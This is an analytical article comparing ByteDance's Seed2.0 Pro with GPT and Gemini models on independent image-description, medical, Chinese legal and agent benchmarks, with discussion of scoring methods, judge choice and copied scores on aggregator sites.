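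Seed2.0 Pro scored about the same on this task as GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 could have scored higher or lower than GPT-5.4, because newer OpenAI models aren't always better at this task. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 55.2, which is lower than GPT-5.4's score.

Seed2.0 Pro does worst on software screens, where it trails GPT-5.4 by 14 points and scores slightly below Seed1.8. ByteDance's image table has no test of software screens, so it wouldn't show this weakness.

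The result for charts and tables is harder to explain. Seed2.0 Pro is 18 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but the two were close on both of ByteDance's chart benchmarks. The cheaper Lite model scored 72.6, so ByteDance can build a model that reads charts well. Perhaps Pro writes shorter descriptions and leaves out numbers that the checklist requires. The model descriptions behind the checklists average 770 words, so a brief summary would miss a lot.

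Wei and colleagues checked whether longer descriptions score higher. They found no significant relationship for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a weak one for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. But they compared longer and shorter descriptions by the same model, which doesn't show whether a model that is always brief scores lower. Telling Seed2.0 Pro to include every number in a chart, then scoring it again, would help show whether brevity lowers its score.

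Lite ranked first among the 25 models, though only 0.2 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The version tested was probably the one from April, which also beat Pro on several of ByteDance's image tests. ByteDance therefore had a model that matched Google's best on this test, but had promoted a different one in February.

### Did Gemini have an advantage?

To create the checklists, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed1.8 each described every picture, then compared and rewrote the descriptions for up to two rounds. The researchers discarded pictures for which the models' descriptions still conflicted, and people checked the remaining descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro then drafted the checklists, so any fact it missed in a picture was less likely to be included.

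This could explain part of its lead over Seed2.0 Pro, but probably not all of it. Seed1.8 also helped write the descriptions and scored only 54.3, and Lite came first without helping. Several of the researchers work for StepFun, a Chinese competitor of ByteDance, but StepFun's own models scored only 36.0 and 48.6.

The choice of judge doesn't seem to affect the ranking much either. The main judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 instead to judge three of the models, scores rose by about six points but the order stayed the same.

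Some evidence also suggests that the scores reflect what people prefer. For five models that had Arena vision ratings, the two rankings matched exactly, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Neither Seed2.0 Pro nor Gemini 3 Pro was among the five, but Arena voters also ranked Gemini 3 Pro above ByteDance's preview model.

### Medical tasks

*MedBench v5* (2026), a medical benchmark from June, has scores for Seed2.0 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so both rivals are newer than the ones ByteDance chose. These are the results for eight of its tasks:

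| Task | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRxPlan | 74.9 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| MedPsychCare | 59.7 | 61.5 | 62.2 |
| MedPsychQA | 68.6 | 68.1 | 71.5 |
| MedRecordGen | 77.4 | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| MedPopular | 76.9 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| MedSummary | 75.9 | 71.9 | 76.0 |
| MedExplain | 54.4 | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| DDx-advanced | 34.7 | 21.3 | 29.3 |

On the first seven tasks, Seed2.0 Pro averages 69.7, compared with 70.4 for GPT-5.5 and 71.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A near tie with newer models is a good result for Seed2.0 Pro. It fits ByteDance's claim of parity, as long as the older GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro wouldn't have done much better than their successors.

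The models differ more on DDx-advanced, which, judging by its name, tests differential diagnosis (working out which of several possible diseases a patient has). The scores are consistent with 150 cases, of which Seed2.0 Pro got 52 right, GPT-5.5 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44. If so, Seed2.0 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5 is about 2.6 standard errors and probably real, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is only one standard error.

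The language of the cases may have helped Seed2.0 Pro. Earlier versions of MedBench tested Chinese medical models, and on DDx-advanced all five general-purpose Chinese models beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Seed2.0 Pro ranked fourth among the five, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max-Preview scored highest, at 45.3. The result is more relevant to a hospital in China than to one in Europe.

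ByteDance Seed's model card reports quite different medical results. Seed2.0 Pro scored 57.7 on OpenAI's HealthBench, below even the small GPT-5 mini at 62.5. As with the professional benchmarks XpertBench and GDPval, the ranking depends on who built the test. Neither medical test shows whether a model's advice would be safe for patients.

### A legal test that favors Seed2.0 Pro

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models on LexEval, a Chinese legal benchmark with 14,150 questions in 23 tasks, and Seed2.0 Pro scored highest. Their report, *PoliLegalLM*, describes a specialized legal model that they built at Zhejiang University with colleagues from Alibaba and a legal technology organization. The outside models they tested included GPT-5 but not GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, so the result can't confirm ByteDance's ranking of Seed2.0 Pro against either rival.

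They also ran an older Chinese benchmark, LawBench, on which Seed2.0 Pro did much worse:

| Benchmark and skill | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5 | Seed2.0 Mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexEval: memorization | 74.9 | 60.2 | 64.9 | 39.9 |
| LexEval: understanding | 88.5 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| LexEval: logical inference | 81.6 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 66.4 |
| LexEval: discrimination | 30.1 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 40.8 |
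| LexEval: writing | 20.2 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 14.8 |
| LexEval: ethics | 73.0 | 69.7 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| **LexEval: average** | 66.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 | 55.4 |
| LawBench: memorization | 45.1 | 45.7 | 69.2 | 33.9 |
| LawBench: understanding | 53.6 | 56.9 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| LawBench: application | 53.3 | 65.4 | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| **LawBench: average** | 52.7 | 59.2 | 54.6 | 50.8 |

Seed2.0 Pro leads GPT-5 by 4.1 points on LexEval, which has far too many questions for a gap that large to be luck. Nearly half of the lead comes from three memorization tasks. Without them, it would be about 2.5 points, mostly from logical inference. Seed2.0 Pro leads the next-best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, by only 0.7 points.

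ByteDance's models seem particularly strong on Chinese law. Seed2.0 Mini beats GPT-5 mini by 25 points on the LexEval memorization tasks, even though ByteDance Seed reported slightly lower scores for Mini than for GPT-5 mini on four of five general knowledge tests. ByteDance probably trained its models on more Chinese legal text than OpenAI did. Their knowledge of Chinese law is useful to a Chinese law firm, but it is weak evidence of how well they would handle another country's law.

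On LawBench, GPT-5 leads Seed2.0 Pro by 6.5 points. Most of that gap comes from the application tasks, such as predicting the charge or sentence from the facts of a case. Seed2.0 Pro ranks first on LexEval and sixth on LawBench among the eight large general models compared, so citing only one of these results would be misleading.

Some of the LawBench scores are suspicious. Mini beats Pro by 24 points on memorization, even though Pro beats Mini by 10 points on LexEval's test of the same skill. A larger model is unlikely to know so much less law than a smaller one from the same family. Pro may have given correct answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't handle.

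The scoring of written answers makes this plausible. Both benchmarks use a measure called ROUGE-L for these, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the stored one. In its usual form, the score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the length of that series as a share of the model's answer and *R* is its length as a share of the stored answer. Suppose the stored answer has 20 words. A model that includes all 20 in the right order in an 80-word explanation has *R* = 1 and *P* = 0.25, so it scores only 0.4. This also helps explain why the best score for writing in the table is about 21, even though these models write fluently.

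Huang and colleagues' third test used 2,000 cases from sources such as police reports and calls to a government hotline. Seed2.0 Pro and GPT-5 have no scores on it. The researchers processed all their data in a secure local system and sent no private information outside, which ruled out models that run only on a company's servers. This limits outside testing in general, because the most realistic documents are often ones that testers can't send to ByteDance, OpenAI or Google.

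### An agent test without competitors

An agent leaderboard published under the GitHub name suyoumo also includes Seed2.0 Pro. Its profile of the model, *doubao-seed-2.0-pro* (unrelated to the reseller's page of the same name), is dated 4 April 2026 and covers 102 tasks. The model attempted each task three times in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. The tasks include repairing broken systems, scheduling work under constraints and combining conflicting reports.

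The model scores 50.2 percent on Pass@1 and 57.5 percent on Pass@3. It scores 41.6 percent on Pass^3, a stricter measure that counts only tasks it solves on all three attempts.

The model is fairly consistent across repeated attempts. It solved roughly 42 percent of the tasks every time, never solved another 42 percent, and had mixed results on the remaining 16 percent, so retrying a failed task usually won't help. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50.2 percent chance of success, Pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) would be about 88 percent and Pass^3 (success in all three) only 13 percent, which is a much wider gap than the real one.

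These shares are approximate. None of the three percentages works out to a whole number of tasks or attempts, so the leaderboard may weight some tasks more than others.

Seed2.0 Pro scored highest on recovering from errors (73.8 out of 100) and lowest on combining information (57.4), which resembles its results on long texts. But it scored exactly 35.0 on seven tasks, four of them about combining information. That looks like a fixed partial mark, perhaps for an answer in the wrong format, so poor reasoning may not fully explain the low average.

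The individual safety tasks also matter to a company that wants to use the model as an agent. Seed2.0 Pro scored 100 on a task about protecting private information but only 7 on one that required it to refuse to reveal secrets. A company that looked only at the average safety score of 68.3 could easily miss the low result, although one bad result doesn't establish a general weakness.

The profile has no scores for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, so the 50.2 percent can't be compared with those models. It can't be compared with ByteDance's agent scores either, because the tasks and the agent program are different.

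### Scores that aren't new evidence

Many websites that compare models don't run any tests. They collect scores from companies and research papers, so the same number on five sites may come from only one measurement. Scores that match ByteDance's to the decimal on several tests are probably copies. Copying also spreads mistakes, such as the misplaced GPT-5.2 score in ByteDance's BrowseComp row.

Wizwand, which collects scores from papers, gives the same LexEval scores for Seed2.0 Pro as the legal study, but its ranking can mislead. It lists Seed2.0 Pro first because it sorts by memorization score. By overall average, Seed2.0 Pro would be tenth, behind nine entries dated January 2026.

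That ranking would be misleading too. The January entries score between 51 and 74 for writing, while the April entries, including Seed2.0 Pro, score between 14 and 29, so the researchers almost certainly graded the two groups' writing tasks differently. Without the four writing tasks, Seed2.0 Pro would average 75.6 and the best January entry 72.9, which puts Seed2.0 Pro first again.
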